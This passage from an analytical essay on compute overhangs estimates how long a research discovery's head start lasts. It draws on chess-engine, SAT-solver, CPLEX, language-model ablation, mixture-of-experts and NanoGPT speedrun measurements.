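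More generally, if a share f of the field's research effort was going into the search, and ideas account for a share s of growth, the lasting advance is

f × s × d

If only a tenth of the field was working on the problem, the advance falls from three months to nine days. Even nine days may be too high an estimate, because the freed researchers join searches that others have already begun. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* quotes Christiano, who describes AI research as having "diminishing returns to simultaneous human effort". If the researcher's company keeps the idea secret, rivals keep searching until July and only her colleagues are free to move on.

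One commenter guessed that making AI look a year better now would bring advanced AI only about half a year closer. Investment, chip development, product building and the training of new researchers all take time, and better AI can speed them up, but by less than a year. The commenter also imagined that somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, about ten years early. The world might then have reached the AI abilities of early 2023 in 2018, five years early. Further growth would have been slower because researchers would already have made the easy improvements and training runs would already have been large.

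I guessed these without data. They match the half in the example above partly by luck, since I could just as easily have attributed a third of the growth to ideas.

### If ideas come from a limited pool

Easy improvements run out if there is only a fixed number of them. In the same comment thread, a researcher at AI Impacts suggested that advances may be like draws from a pool without replacement. The researcher thought this was closer to reality than the two models of progress that AI Impacts had compared with data. If so, once someone finds an idea early, nobody can add the same improvement again later.

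Suppose each idea in the pool has a constant chance of discovery, with an average wait of w years. After t years, the probability that nobody else would yet have found the researcher's idea is e^(−t/w). If other growth stays tenfold a year, her expected lead is that probability times L/r.

| Years since her discovery | Expected lead in months, average wait of six months | Expected lead in months, average wait of five years |
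|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 3.8 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

How long the lead lasts depends almost entirely on w. If several laboratories need an idea and are looking for it, six months is a reasonable guess for w, and the lead is nearly gone after a year. An obscure idea in a neglected field could give a lead that outlasts several generations of chips.

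If the pool is limited, the advance from freed rivals doesn't last either. They empty the pool sooner, but once it is empty in both histories, both have the same methods and chips. Conjecture's essay accepts a version of this when it describes progress as an S-curve, which looks exponential until researchers have exhausted a line of work. Raising the early part of an S-curve doesn't raise its top, but it can still matter a great deal if the dangerous level lies on the steep part, because AI would then reach that level sooner.

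### If progress stops after the jump

In Gao's thought experiment with the button, the lead disappears in another way. Advanced AI is ten years away, and progress jumps ahead by five years, then halts for five years. AI reaches the level due in year one a year early, the level due in year five a full five years early, and the level due in year six on time.

In the researcher's case, growth never pauses, and the lead ends in July because the history without the January discovery makes the same jump then. In the button case, the history without the button press never jumps, and catches up by ordinary growth while the other stands still. Only this second kind of fading is visible in a record of what happened. Somebody who watched AI after the January discovery would see capabilities step up and continue above their old trend indefinitely, with no sign that the lead had ended in July.

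Gao meant the button as an extreme case of an overhang that somebody would almost certainly have used up anyway, and whose early use has no later effects. At the opposite extreme, Gao imagined an overhang that is the only obstacle to human-level AI, so closing it sooner brings human-level AI sooner by the same amount. In the worked example, this case corresponds to a threshold at or just below 300 units, which the January history crosses on the first day.

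### Which assumptions give a lasting lead

The table applies each assumption to the same threefold idea, six months early, with growth of tenfold a year except in the hyperbolic case.

| Assumption | How much sooner AI reaches much higher levels |
|---|---|
| Others find the idea in July and nothing else changes | Not at all |
| Nobody else ever finds it | 5.7 months |
| The whole field was stuck on it and moves on | 3 months, while ideas last |
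| A tenth of the field was working on it and moves on | 9 days, while ideas last |
| Limited pool, average wait of five years | 3.8 months after two years, 0.8 after ten |
| Hyperbolic growth | 4 months |

The jump is immediate in every row, even the one where it later fades completely. A lead can also last without an immediate jump. Suppose the idea needs chips that arrive only in August, but nobody else would ever have found it. Capabilities then don't change in January, but from August onwards AI is permanently 5.7 months ahead.

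## How large were the overhangs in chess, logic solving and production planning?

Nobody can measure today's compute overhang directly, because that would require methods nobody has found yet. Past overhangs are easier to measure. If someone runs a modern program on a computer from 1994, anything it does beyond the best programs of 1994 is something that computer could already have done with better software.

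The reverse test runs an old program on a new computer and measures the compute-equivalent gain on modern hardware. If the new method is a scale-dependent improvement, which helps more on fast machines than on slow ones, the two tests give different results, and only running the new program on the old machine shows what that machine could have done.

### Chess on a 1994 desktop

In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue was a supercomputer with 30 processors and 480 chips built for chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, hippke tried to find out how small a computer could have beaten Kasparov with better software.

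Hippke simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish 8, a strong chess program from 2016, played slower versions of itself and a series of older programs. To imitate a slower computer, hippke limited the number of nodes, or positions, that Stockfish could search during a game. Hippke then used old benchmarks to convert nodes to MIPS (millions of instructions per second, a common measure of processor speed), and MIPS to the year when computers of that speed were on sale.

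Kasparov's chess rating was about 2850 Elo points. Stockfish, a chess program, was rated about 3400 at 100,000 MIPS and below 3000 at a few thousand, and it dropped to Kasparov's level only at 68 MIPS. The 486DX4, a desktop processor from 1994, ran at about 70 MIPS, so an ordinary desktop running Stockfish could have played as well as Kasparov three years before Deep Blue beat him.

Hippke estimated that the overhang at its widest was slightly more than ten years, with the programs of the time needing 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for the same strength. The conversion to MIPS could be off by 20%, and the number of years by up to two, but neither error matters much compared with a factor of 100. A more serious problem is that Hippke kept memory constant, which may have given the simulated old machines more memory than real ones had.

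The overhang was smaller on 386-era computers (the 386 was the 486's predecessor), because a very slow machine can't do much with any method. Programs based on neural networks also did worse on old hardware. Leela Chess Zero, which can beat conventional programs on modern machines, reached about 3000 points on a 200 MHz Pentium, but Stockfish reached the same level with half as much compute. Some neural networks are too large to run on old machines at all. The best method for a new computer may therefore be a poor guide to what an old one could have done.

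### A second measurement

In July 2021 hippke repeated the experiment in *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, this time using measurements of how many positions Stockfish searched per second on real computers. The starting point was a published rating of 3302, at 17.5 million positions per move. Hippke then halved the thinking time again and again and recorded how much strength each halving cost. These are some of the results:

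| Positions searched per move | Elo rating | Points lost in the latest halving |
|---|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 | |
| 8.7 million | 3288 | 14 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 | 35 |
| 137,000 | 2977 | 53 |
| 68,000 | 2802 | 175 |
| 17,000 | 2439 | 277 |
| 4,300 | 1903 | 335 |

The figures are noisy, but halving the compute clearly reduces performance far more on a slow machine than on a fast one. The overhang is therefore smaller on older machines.

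Hippke now concluded that Stockfish would have reached Kasparov's level on a home computer in 1997 rather than 1994, and that the home chess programs of the time reached it only in about 2006, which still left an overhang of roughly ten years. But the benchmarks in the same post point to a date earlier than 1997. Interpolating in its table gives about 83,000 positions per move for a rating of 2850. At 22.5 seconds per move, the pace on which the starting rating is based, that is about 3,700 positions a second. A 386 from 1989 reached 1,000 and a 75 MHz Pentium from 1995 reached 6,200, so 1994 looks about right.

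The benchmarks also allow a rough check on the size of the overhang. Running on a 1,200 MHz Athlon processor, Shredder 9, a leading program in 2005, surpassed the best human players. Judging by its speed on a later Athlon, Stockfish would search just under 400,000 positions a second on that machine, about a hundred times the speed it needs to match Kasparov. That puts the overhang at the bottom of hippke's range.

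### Did chess programs just adapt to bigger computers?

Paul Christiano asked how much of the progress in chess programs came from adapting them to bigger computers. If most of it did, new programs would have little advantage over old ones on old machines, and much of the apparent software progress would depend on hardware. Christiano also wanted to see the reverse test, an old program run on new hardware, which hippke reported in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021).

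Hippke first set Rebel 6, an old version of a program that had won a computer chess championship in 1992, against a current version of Stockfish on the same modern computer. This attempt failed because Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which shows that Stockfish is better but not by how much. Going by their published ratings, Rebel would draw about one game in 2,200.

Hippke therefore compared two closer versions, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, good home processors became only about eight times faster at running Stockfish. Eight times as much compute raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. The gap between the two versions is 379 points on an independent rating list and 631 in the developers' own tests, which exaggerate differences because versions of the same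 program play each other. Hardware therefore explains 30% to 50% of the improvement and software the rest. Hippke tested only games lasting 30 seconds or less and assumed that longer ones would give similar results.

Software efficiency on modern machines rose by a factor of 32 in eight years, doubling every 1.6 years. On much slower machines, it rose roughly a hundredfold between Shredder 9 in 2005 and Stockfish 8 in 2016, doubling about every 1.7 years. The two rates come from different programs and years, so their close agreement is partly luck. Still, such similar rates on fast and slow machines are hard to reconcile with the idea that new chess programs are better mainly because they suit bigger computers.

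If anything, Stockfish was at a disadvantage on the old machines. Its developers test changes in fast games on modern computers. Hippke doubted that anyone had tuned it for much slower ones, and guessed that doing so might make it a few times more efficient on them.

### Logic solvers twenty years apart

SAT, short for satisfiability, is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be true. For example, "(a or b) and (not a or c) and (not b or not c)" is satisfiable because it is true when a and c are true and b is false. Three variables have only eight combinations to try, but each additional variable doubles that number. Engineers use SAT solvers, programs that search the combinations cleverly, for tasks such as finding faults in chip designs.

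Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, ran both tests on real machines. Their old computer had a 467 MHz Pentium III from 1999, and their new one, from 2019, had Xeon processors. They ran three old solvers and three new ones on 200 problems, with a limit of 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each problem. The table gives the number of problems solved.

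| Solver | 1999 computer | 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCal (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat19 (2019) | 77 | 195 |

Twenty years of better software improved results about as much as twenty years of faster hardware. On the 1999 computer, the old solvers solved 53 problems on average and the new ones solved 94. On the 2019 computer, the old solvers averaged 80, slightly fewer than the new solvers managed on the 1999 computer. If a problem counts as solved when at least one of the three solvers manages it, the new solvers on the old computer and the old solvers on the new computer each solved 124.

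That comparison somewhat overstates the software's contribution. Fichte and colleagues left out solvers that use several processors at once, because the old computer couldn't have run them properly, so the old solvers could use only part of the 2019 machine's capacity. The old solvers also ran on operating systems and compilers their developers had never seen, though Fichte and colleagues considered it fairer to give the new solvers modern ones.

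More surprisingly, new software and new hardware help more together than the sum of their separate gains. Starting from 53 solved problems, new hardware alone adds 27 and new software alone adds 41, but together they add 138. Much of the benefit of the new solvers therefore appears only on fast machines, as with the scale-dependent improvements in language models. The clearest example is MapleSat19, which won a major solver competition in 2019. It was the best of the six solvers on the 2019 computer, but on the 1999 computer it solved only four more problems than Grasp, which was 23 years older. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation, but suspected that its developers had tuned it strongly for modern hardware.

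Christiano's suspicion therefore fits SAT better than chess. Someone who ran MapleSat19 only on the 2019 computer would greatly overestimate what it could have done in 1999. SAT still had an overhang, since the three new solvers between them solved 124 problems on the 1999 computer, against 87 for the three old ones.

### The 3-SAT algorithm of October 2026

In October 2026 AI systems at OpenAI and Anthropic found much faster algorithms, in theory, for 3-SAT, the version of SAT in which each bracket joins three variables or their negations. Since 1999 many computer scientists had believed the exponential time hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs time of at least 2^(cn) for n variables, where c is a fixed number above zero. As Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains, OpenAI's algorithm refutes this. Apart from less important factors, its running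 time is 2 to a power that grows like

n × log log n / √(log n)

This power grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of n, so for a large enough formula the new algorithm wins.

OpenAI's algorithm tries every combination unless the formula is enormous. It would be a clear case of an overhang if anyone could use it to solve formulas faster on existing computers. But according to *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* (2026) by Stefan Szeider, one of the three researchers behind the time-leap experiment, the formula must have at least 2^131071 variables and clauses (the bracketed parts of the formula) before the algorithm does anything else. That number has more than 39,000 digits, and no computer could store such a formula.

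OpenAI's algorithm therefore doesn't help practical solvers, which are already much better than trying every combination. Although it is one of the most important discoveries ever made about SAT, its compute-equivalent gain is at most 1 on any formula a real machine can hold. Szeider's calculation doesn't cover Anthropic's algorithm or the simpler versions that other researchers published within days, and someone may still turn the underlying idea into a useful program.

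The discovery also gave only a very short head start. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October without human input, and OpenAI's model independently found a similar result at about the same time. OpenAI announced its proof ten days later. The hypothesis had stood for 27 years, but two companies refuted it almost simultaneously once their AI systems were capable of doing so.

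### A production plan that would have taken 82 years

The most famous figure for an overhang comes from a 2010 report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which said that computers solved a certain production-planning problem 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000. LessWrong's article on computing overhang cites the figure as an example.

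The problem is a linear program. A planner chooses quantities to get the best value of some total, such as the lowest cost, and each limit on labour, materials or storage applies to a simple sum of those quantities. The figure appears to come from a measurement described by Robert Bixby, who worked for many years on CPLEX, a leading program for such problems. In *Computational Progress in Linear and Mixed Integer Programming*, Bixby (2015) reports running three versions of CPLEX on the same 2 GHz Pentium 4, using a plan with 401,640 constraints and 1,584,000 variables.

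| CPLEX version | Time on the Pentium 4 | Speed-up over 1988 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (1988) | 29.8 days | 1 |
| 5.0 (1997) | 1.5 hours | 480 |
| 9.0 (2003) | 59.1 seconds | 43,500 |

This was a reverse test, which measured the software factor by running old software on a new computer. The figure of 82 years on a 1988 computer was calculated by multiplying 29.8 days by the hardware factor of 1,000. By the same arithmetic, a 1988 computer running the 2003 software would have needed about 16 hours, if the plan fitted in its memory, which is doubtful with over a million variables.

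The plan was also an unusually favourable example for software. *A Brief History of Linear and Mixed-Integer Programming Computation* (Bixby, 2012) gives average speedups for a collection of linear programs from 1988 to 2004. Better algorithms made solving them about 3,300 times faster, and better machines about 1,600 times. The software gain was therefore about twice the hardware gain, compared with 43 times for the plan, which gained 13 times as much from software as the average problem did.

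Integer programs, in which some quantities must be whole numbers, gained even more from better software. A company can't build half a warehouse, for example, and such restrictions make planning much harder. Bixby estimated that today's software on a 1991 computer would solve these problems about 400 times faster than 1991 software on a 2015 computer. He seems to have calculated this from separate estimates of software and hardware progress, so the figure assumes that new software would keep its full advantage on a 1991 machine, which is risky to assume given the SAT results.

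### How much would one discovery have delivered?

Hippke inferred from the chess results that future algorithms would probably get two to three orders of magnitude more out of today's hardware. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow that anyone could have had the whole gain at once. A retrospective test combines ten or twenty years of improvements on the old machine, while a researcher who makes a discovery in January has only that one improvement.

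In production planning, no single idea would have let anyone in 1988 solve the plan in a minute. The factor of 480 in the nine years to 1997 and the further factor of about 90 in the six years to 2003 both amount to a doubling about every year. The overhang of 43,000 therefore looks much like fifteen years of steady work, although three measurements can't show whether the progress within each period was smooth. The program was also still using the simplex method, which George Dantzig had proposed in 1947.

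In 2007, Bixby measured how much each new version of CPLEX sped up the solving of integer programs. He ran versions going back to 1991 on identical computers, using 1,892 real problems. Multiplying the average speedups from one version to the next gives a factor of more than 29,000. The largest speedup, in 1998, was a little over tenfold, and the next largest was about 5.5-fold. Excluding 1998, the average was a little over twofold per version.

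Even the tenfold step combined many ideas, which mathematicians had published over some thirty years and commercial programs had hardly used. In the 1980s, researchers had modified two commercial programs to show that some of these ideas worked on real problems. In 1998 the CPLEX developers added as many of them as they could. This was a real overhang, and it counts against the assumption that competitors will soon pick up any useful idea. But a mathematician who had found one of these ideas a few months earlier would have changed nothing, because it would still have gone unused for years.

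SAT solvers show a similar pattern, with little improvement in most years and a jump in performance every three to five years. In *The SAT Museum*, Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023) ran solvers from 1992 to 2022, most of them competition winners, on the same hardware and six sets of problems. One jump came around 2006, when solvers began to simplify formulas before searching them. Biere and colleagues warn that developers tune new solvers on problems from earlier competitions, but the newer solvers also did better on problems from 2002, so tuning probably doesn't explain most of the progress.

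The best evidence that a few ideas can produce a large jump comes from solvers that the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote to illustrate different periods of the field, which Fichte and colleagues included in their experiment. Knuth wrote them all in the same plain style, so differences between them mostly reflect the methods. On the 1999 computer, his basic search program solved 6 of the 200 problems. His version with clause learning, in which the solver records the cause of each dead end so that it never repeats the mistake, solved 31. On the 2019 computer, the two programs solved 4 and 98. Clause learning came with several related techniques, so the improvement isn't quite due to a single idea, but someone who had found these techniques together early could have solved many more problems on machines that already existed.

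Hindsight also exaggerates the overhang because some later methods needed later computers to discover them, even if they can run on earlier ones. Stockfish's developers play thousands of fast games to find out whether a small change helps. According to *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)*, a good 2021 home processor searches about 11,500 times as many positions a second as the 1995 Pentium. The Pentium would need more than 31 years to search as many positions as the newer processor does in one day of testing. A 1994 desktop could have run a program as strong as Kasparov, but its owner had no practical way to develop Stockfish on it.

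## How much more have new methods drawn from the same hardware in language models?

Researchers train small language models on modern chips, some with old methods and some with new ones, and compare how much compute each needs to reach the same loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token. Nobody has trained a language model with today's methods on machines from 2012, the way Fichte and colleagues ran new SAT solvers on a computer from 1999.

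### Taking a modern model apart

A statistical analysis of hundreds of models estimated that better methods made language-model training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which a group at MIT first released in November 2025, tried to identify the methods responsible.

The group began with ablations on a tiny modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters. They replaced one part with an older equivalent and measured how much more compute the altered model needed.

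| Newer method | Older method | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling signals before each layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87 |
| AdamW, a rule for adjusting parameters | Plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU, a function inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17 |
| Newer timetables for the size of adjustments | Older timetables | under 1.05 |

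They then put four older parts back at once, to get something close to the transformer of 2017. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the modern version would be 3.55 times as efficient as the older one, but it was only 1.33 times as efficient. The group compares this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it, so the swap exaggerates how much the newer engine contributed. This matters for head starts because a researcher with a new idea adds it to the methods of the day, and removing the same idea from a later model is a poor guide to what the researcher would have gained.

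A University of Chicago team had run a similar test on a model with 165 million parameters. Their guest article for Epoch AI reports that three small improvements together were worth about 3.5x. It also quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as writing that leading companies often find gains of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x, and very occasionally 10x.

The MIT group's next experiment compared transformers with LSTMs at a range of sizes. Between old and modern transformers, the gap stayed about the same as the models grew. Between LSTMs and transformers, it widened. The group later revised the paper, and the two versions give somewhat different gains:

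| Training compute | Gain, first version | Gain, revised version |
|---|---|---|
| About 10^15 operations | 6.3 | 7.9 |
| Between 3 × 10^16 and 10^17 | 26 to 28 | 29 |
| Typical of notable models in 2017 (extrapolated) | 91 | 77 |
| 1.3 × 10^22, the level for 2023 (extrapolated) | 725 | 352 |

The figure of 28 at 10^17 comes from Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*. The last row is for transformers that split their compute between model size and data as OpenAI recommended in 2020.

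The group then combined the gains from all the methods at the compute that notable models used each year, which had been growing about fourfold annually. In the first version, the total gain over an LSTM reaches 21,400x by 2025. This is the product of 846x from the transformer, nearly 10x from a better balance of model size and training data, and about 2.6x from everything else, including an assumed 2x for mixture-of-experts designs.

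Forethought compares this with a world in which training compute stayed at 10^18 operations. There the same methods give only 155x. Efficiency doubles about every 7 months along the historical path but about every 13 months at the fixed scale, and even that slower rate depends on one idea. Extending the rise from 6x to 28x by another factor of ten gives roughly 60x for the transformer alone at 10^18. That leaves a factor of two or three for eight years of other work, or one doubling about every six years. (The first version of the paper also mentions a total of only about 20x at 10^18, which is hard to square with its own curve.)

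The small numbers are measurements, but the large ones are extrapolated, because the group trained no LSTM with more than about 10^17 operations. Epoch AI objects, in a newsletter on software progress, that the extrapolation spans five orders of magnitude. Other estimates of the transformer's gain are lower, at 20x to 50x around 10^19 operations and 60x in the statistical analysis. If the curve is already a little high in 2017, it could be much too high in 2023, and the revision did roughly halve the 2023 figure. The group also acknowledges that LSTMs might scale better with more thorough tuning, which few people have attempted because the field moved on. I find it convincing that the transformer's advantage grows with compute, since a study of speech models also found that transformers improved faster than LSTMs, but the figure of 21,400 is far less certain.

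### Dividing compute between size and data

A developer with ten times as much compute can train a larger model, train on more text, or do some of each. In 2020 OpenAI researchers recommended putting most of the increase into the model. In 2022 DeepMind researchers found that model size and data should grow at about the same rate. They demonstrated this with Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and beat DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher when both were trained with the same amount of compute.

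*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* calculates how much extra compute developers would have needed if they had followed the earlier advice. The two rules are about equally good at 10^20 operations. By 1.3 × 10^22, using the better rule is equivalent to having 3.7 times as much compute, and by 2025 nearly 10 times, because the two rules recommend increasingly different models as compute grows. These calculations assume DeepMind's formula is correct, and nobody knows how many developers followed the earlier advice.

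The change required no new chips and hardly any new code. Anyone about to begin a large training run could have used it immediately, so it is one of the purest cases of a compute overhang in language models. However, a university group with 10^20 operations would have gained nothing from knowing the better rule.

### The same idea, found early or late

A scale-dependent improvement with a growing gain has more effect on the day somebody finds it if that day comes later, because more hardware is waiting for it. Suppose the largest training run uses 1 unit of compute in year 0 and four times as much each year. A new method has a compute-equivalent gain of

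G = 1.5 × C^(1/4)

where C is the number of units. The gain therefore doubles whenever compute grows sixteenfold, which is a slower rise than the transformer's.

| Year | Compute (C) | Gain (G) | Effective compute, idea found in year 0 | Effective compute, idea found in year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 16 | 3 | 48 | 16 |
| 4 | 256 | 6 | 1,536 | 256, then 1,536 |

If someone finds the idea in year 0, effective compute rises by half, equal to about three and a half months of growth in compute, and then grows 5.7-fold a year instead of fourfold. If nobody finds the idea until year 4, effective compute grows fourfold a year and then jumps sixfold, equal to more than fifteen months of growth. That jump delivers in a single training run the gain that the early discovery spreads over four years. From then on, effective compute is the same in both cases, as in the simplest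 model of a head start.

By the MIT group's extrapolation, a world that had used LSTMs until 2023 would have gained several hundredfold from switching to transformers, compared with under a hundredfold in 2017. I doubt the gain would have been quite so large. Companies bought so much hardware after 2017 partly because transformers made good use of it. With LSTMs they would probably have bought less, leaving less hardware for transformers to run on in 2023.

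Someone who finds an idea early also has trouble recognising its value. A 1.5x gain is easy to miss in the noise of small experiments, especially when the old method has had years of tuning. The University of Chicago team gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a transformer needs while it runs. When it appeared in 2019, researchers tried it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major problem, and saw little benefit. Several large models, including Google's PaLM, later used it. Because it became important only when models outgrew their chips' memory, discovering it six months earlier would have made almost no difference.

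Forethought concludes from this that such an overhang can only get so big, because the gain becomes harder to miss as compute grows. If nobody had invented the transformer by 2026, even a very bad implementation might be 100 times better than an LSTM, rather than 1,000 times, and would still obviously win. An undiscovered idea like this therefore becomes more valuable each year but less likely to stay undiscovered. In the limited-pool model, the idea's average wait w gets shorter as hardware accumulates, so a head start late in the process is worth more per month but probably lasts fewer months.

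### Mixture-of-experts designs

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, many layers contain a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Such a model might have 17.5 billion parameters in total but use only 0.85 billion for each token. These active parameters determine how many operations each token takes.

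*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* didn't test this design and assumed a constant gain of 2x, which is probably too low. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models for the Chinese company Ant Group and fitted a formula to the results. The gain grew with compute and as the share of active experts fell. For a model that activates about 3% of its experts, they predicted a gain of more than 7x at 10^22 operations.

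They then tested the prediction on two models trained with much more compute than the experiments behind the formula. One was the mixture-of-experts model with 0.85 billion active parameters described above, and the other was a dense model with 6.1 billion. They trained both on the same trillion tokens, and the mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute. Under the fitted formula, this design's gain grows by about a quarter with each tenfold increase in compute, so it would be about 4.5x at 10^20 and, if the formula holds that far, about 14x at 10^25.

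Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, had estimated larger gains of 20x at 10^20 operations and more than 40x beyond 10^25, based on more than 100 experiments with models of up to 3.7 billion parameters. Their estimate at 10^20 is four times that of Tian and colleagues. Tian and colleagues' estimate is more credible because they checked it on a real pair of models. Both groups found that the gain rises slowly with compute. Krajewski and colleagues' figures imply a rise of about 15% for each tenfold increase in compute, whereas the transformer's gain over the LSTM roughly doubled.

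A 2022 study had found the opposite, that mixture-of-experts models lose their advantage as they grow. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the disagreement to training data. The earlier study trained every model on 130 billion tokens, but mixture-of-experts models need more text than dense ones, so the large ones had too little. A commenter under *on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, a LessWrong post about the MIT paper, makes a similar point with figures from another study. Activating one part in 8 of the model gives a gain of about 3x, and activating one part in 32 gives about 6x, but the best amount of text per active parameter rises by the same factors. A developer without enough good text therefore can't get the full gain, however many chips are available.

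There is also some theoretical reason to doubt that the gains depend on scale. According to *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), adding experts can in some cases change mainly the constants in a scaling law rather than its exponents. The gain would then be about the same at every scale.

All these gains are measured in arithmetic operations, but the same hardware runs some designs more efficiently than others. Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026) studied this difference at Amazon in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*. When they counted only operations, sparser models were always better. With 3.3 × 10^21 operations, the best design was the sparsest they considered, which left 98.5% of its parameters inactive for each token. They then asked what four servers of Nvidia B200 chips could train in five days. Beyond 96% inactive, the servers couldn't finish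 the required training in time, because very sparse models leave the chips working well below their rated speed. Under that limit, a less sparse design reached a lower loss. In test runs with models of up to 250 billion parameters, the ranking of designs changed depending on whether they counted operations or hardware time. A compute-equivalent gain can therefore overstate how much a method will help on a particular set of chips.

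Researchers placed a mixture-of-experts layer between LSTM layers in 2017, but the design became dominant only years later, after others had improved the routing, made the experts smaller and trained the models on more text. A few months' head start on the original idea would have given little advantage, as with the integer-programming techniques that CPLEX adopted in 1998.

### Better data

According to Epoch AI's newsletter, algorithms probably don't explain most of the recent progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If software improved tenfold a year, which is the newsletter's best estimate, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times more efficient than GPT-2, but their designs don't seem different enough to account for that. The newsletter suggests that much of the gain came from the training text, which developers now filter, rewrite and increasingly generate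 with other models, at a cost of billions of dollars a year.

Measured gains from data vary a lot. One group claimed a tenfold gain for its filtered collection of web text, but in the group's own tests, which used 10^20 to 10^22 operations, most of the common collections were within a factor of three of each other. Collections are also hard to compare because a model gets a lower loss on text that resembles its training data.

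The largest figures come from distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a large one. DistilBERT kept 97% of the abilities of Google's BERT with 3% of the training compute, a reduction of about 33x, but it needed a trained BERT to learn from. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, which is the access effect that Pilz and colleagues described. It is less useful to a company that wants an ability no model has yet.

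Data filtering may become less useful as compute grows. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which found that filtering helps when compute is scarce, but that its benefit shrinks with more compute until the best policy is not to filter at all. An idea like this gives the largest gain if someone finds it early. Growth in compute would then erode that gain even if nobody else ever found the idea.

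### Training records on eight chips

A public competition provides the cleanest test of methods on the same hardware. In 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a program that trained the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, in 45 minutes on eight H100s. Others have since been trying to reach the same loss, 3.28, in less time on the same hardware.

| Date | Time |
|---|---|
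| 2024, Karpathy's program | 45 minutes |
| January 2025 | about 3 minutes |
| Autumn 2025 | 2 minutes 20 seconds |
| May 2026 | 81.2 seconds |
| June 2026 | 77.3 seconds |

The first three times come from *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*. The fourth comes from djdumpling's *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), and the last from a post collected on Backlist's *@ypwang61* (2026).

The same eight chips now do the job 35 times faster than they did in 2024. Other estimates imply much smaller gains. The MIT group found that the best-known changes to the transformer since 2017 add only 1.33x at small scale, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* allows perhaps 10x for all changes to the core learning algorithm since 2018 apart from the transformer itself. The gap is partly because the competition measures time, so contestants gain from 8-bit arithmetic and faster communication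 between chips, neither of which reduces the number of operations. They have also tried many more ideas than the MIT group tested in its handful of ablations, and tuned them for one model and one target. Even so, the 35x speedup suggests that small models had more room for improvement than the ablations imply.

The record time fell fifteenfold by January 2025 but only about 2.3-fold in the following seventeen months. djdumpling's team took 0.6 seconds off the record after dozens of failed experiments. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, regards the competition as a small-scale version of real pre-training research, and as of April had counted four recent records by AI agents. An AI system also set the June record. In a related contest, where entrants may change only the optimiser and a few settings, two coding agents did about 10,000 runs in two weeks. According to Prime Intellect's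 *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), they used about 14,000 chip-hours and reduced the number of training steps from 2,990 to 2,930. That 2% improvement is small for so much compute, which fits the wash-out argument's premise that testing ideas requires hardware.

It is unclear whether the same tricks would help with a large model. At 40% of the chips' rated speed, the June run used about 2.5 × 10^17 operations, roughly a two-billionth of what xAI used for Grok 4. Karpathy has tested part of this gap in scale with nanochat, a program for training a model to match the full GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that many of nanochat's improvements came from the smaller competition. In January 2026, nanochat reached GPT-2's ability in 3.04 hours on eight H100s for about $73, while OpenAI had needed a week and about $43,000 in 2019. Part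 of that 600-fold saving came from cheaper computing rather than better methods.

Later records did use the same hardware. The time had fallen to 2.76 hours by 5 February, according to nanochat's table. An AI-generated log, *NanoChat Training Summary and Status* (lzwjava, 2026), gives a June record of 1.65 hours. If the log is right, five months of work made the training 1.8 times faster.

One of those improvements corrected a setting that had been chosen on a smaller model. Contributors had experimented on a 12-layer model to decide how much text the model should process before each adjustment. Mintlify's guide to nanochat reports that the larger model, with 26 layers, did better with twice as much, and that the correction saved 5% of the time. The contributors then wrote a rule that changes the amount with the model's depth. Such settings are easy to retune across a tenfold difference in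 size, but a company that spends months on one enormous run can't retune everything at full scale.

Muon, an optimiser that helped contestants cut the early times, is the best evidence that a trick from the competition can work at large scale. Moonshot AI later used a version of it to train Kimi K2, a model with a trillion parameters. The MIT group's results are also encouraging, because their modern and old transformers improved with size at nearly the same rate, although the largest had only 29 million parameters. It is fairly safe to conclude that some of the 35x gain holds at large scale, but nobody has published an experiment that shows how much.

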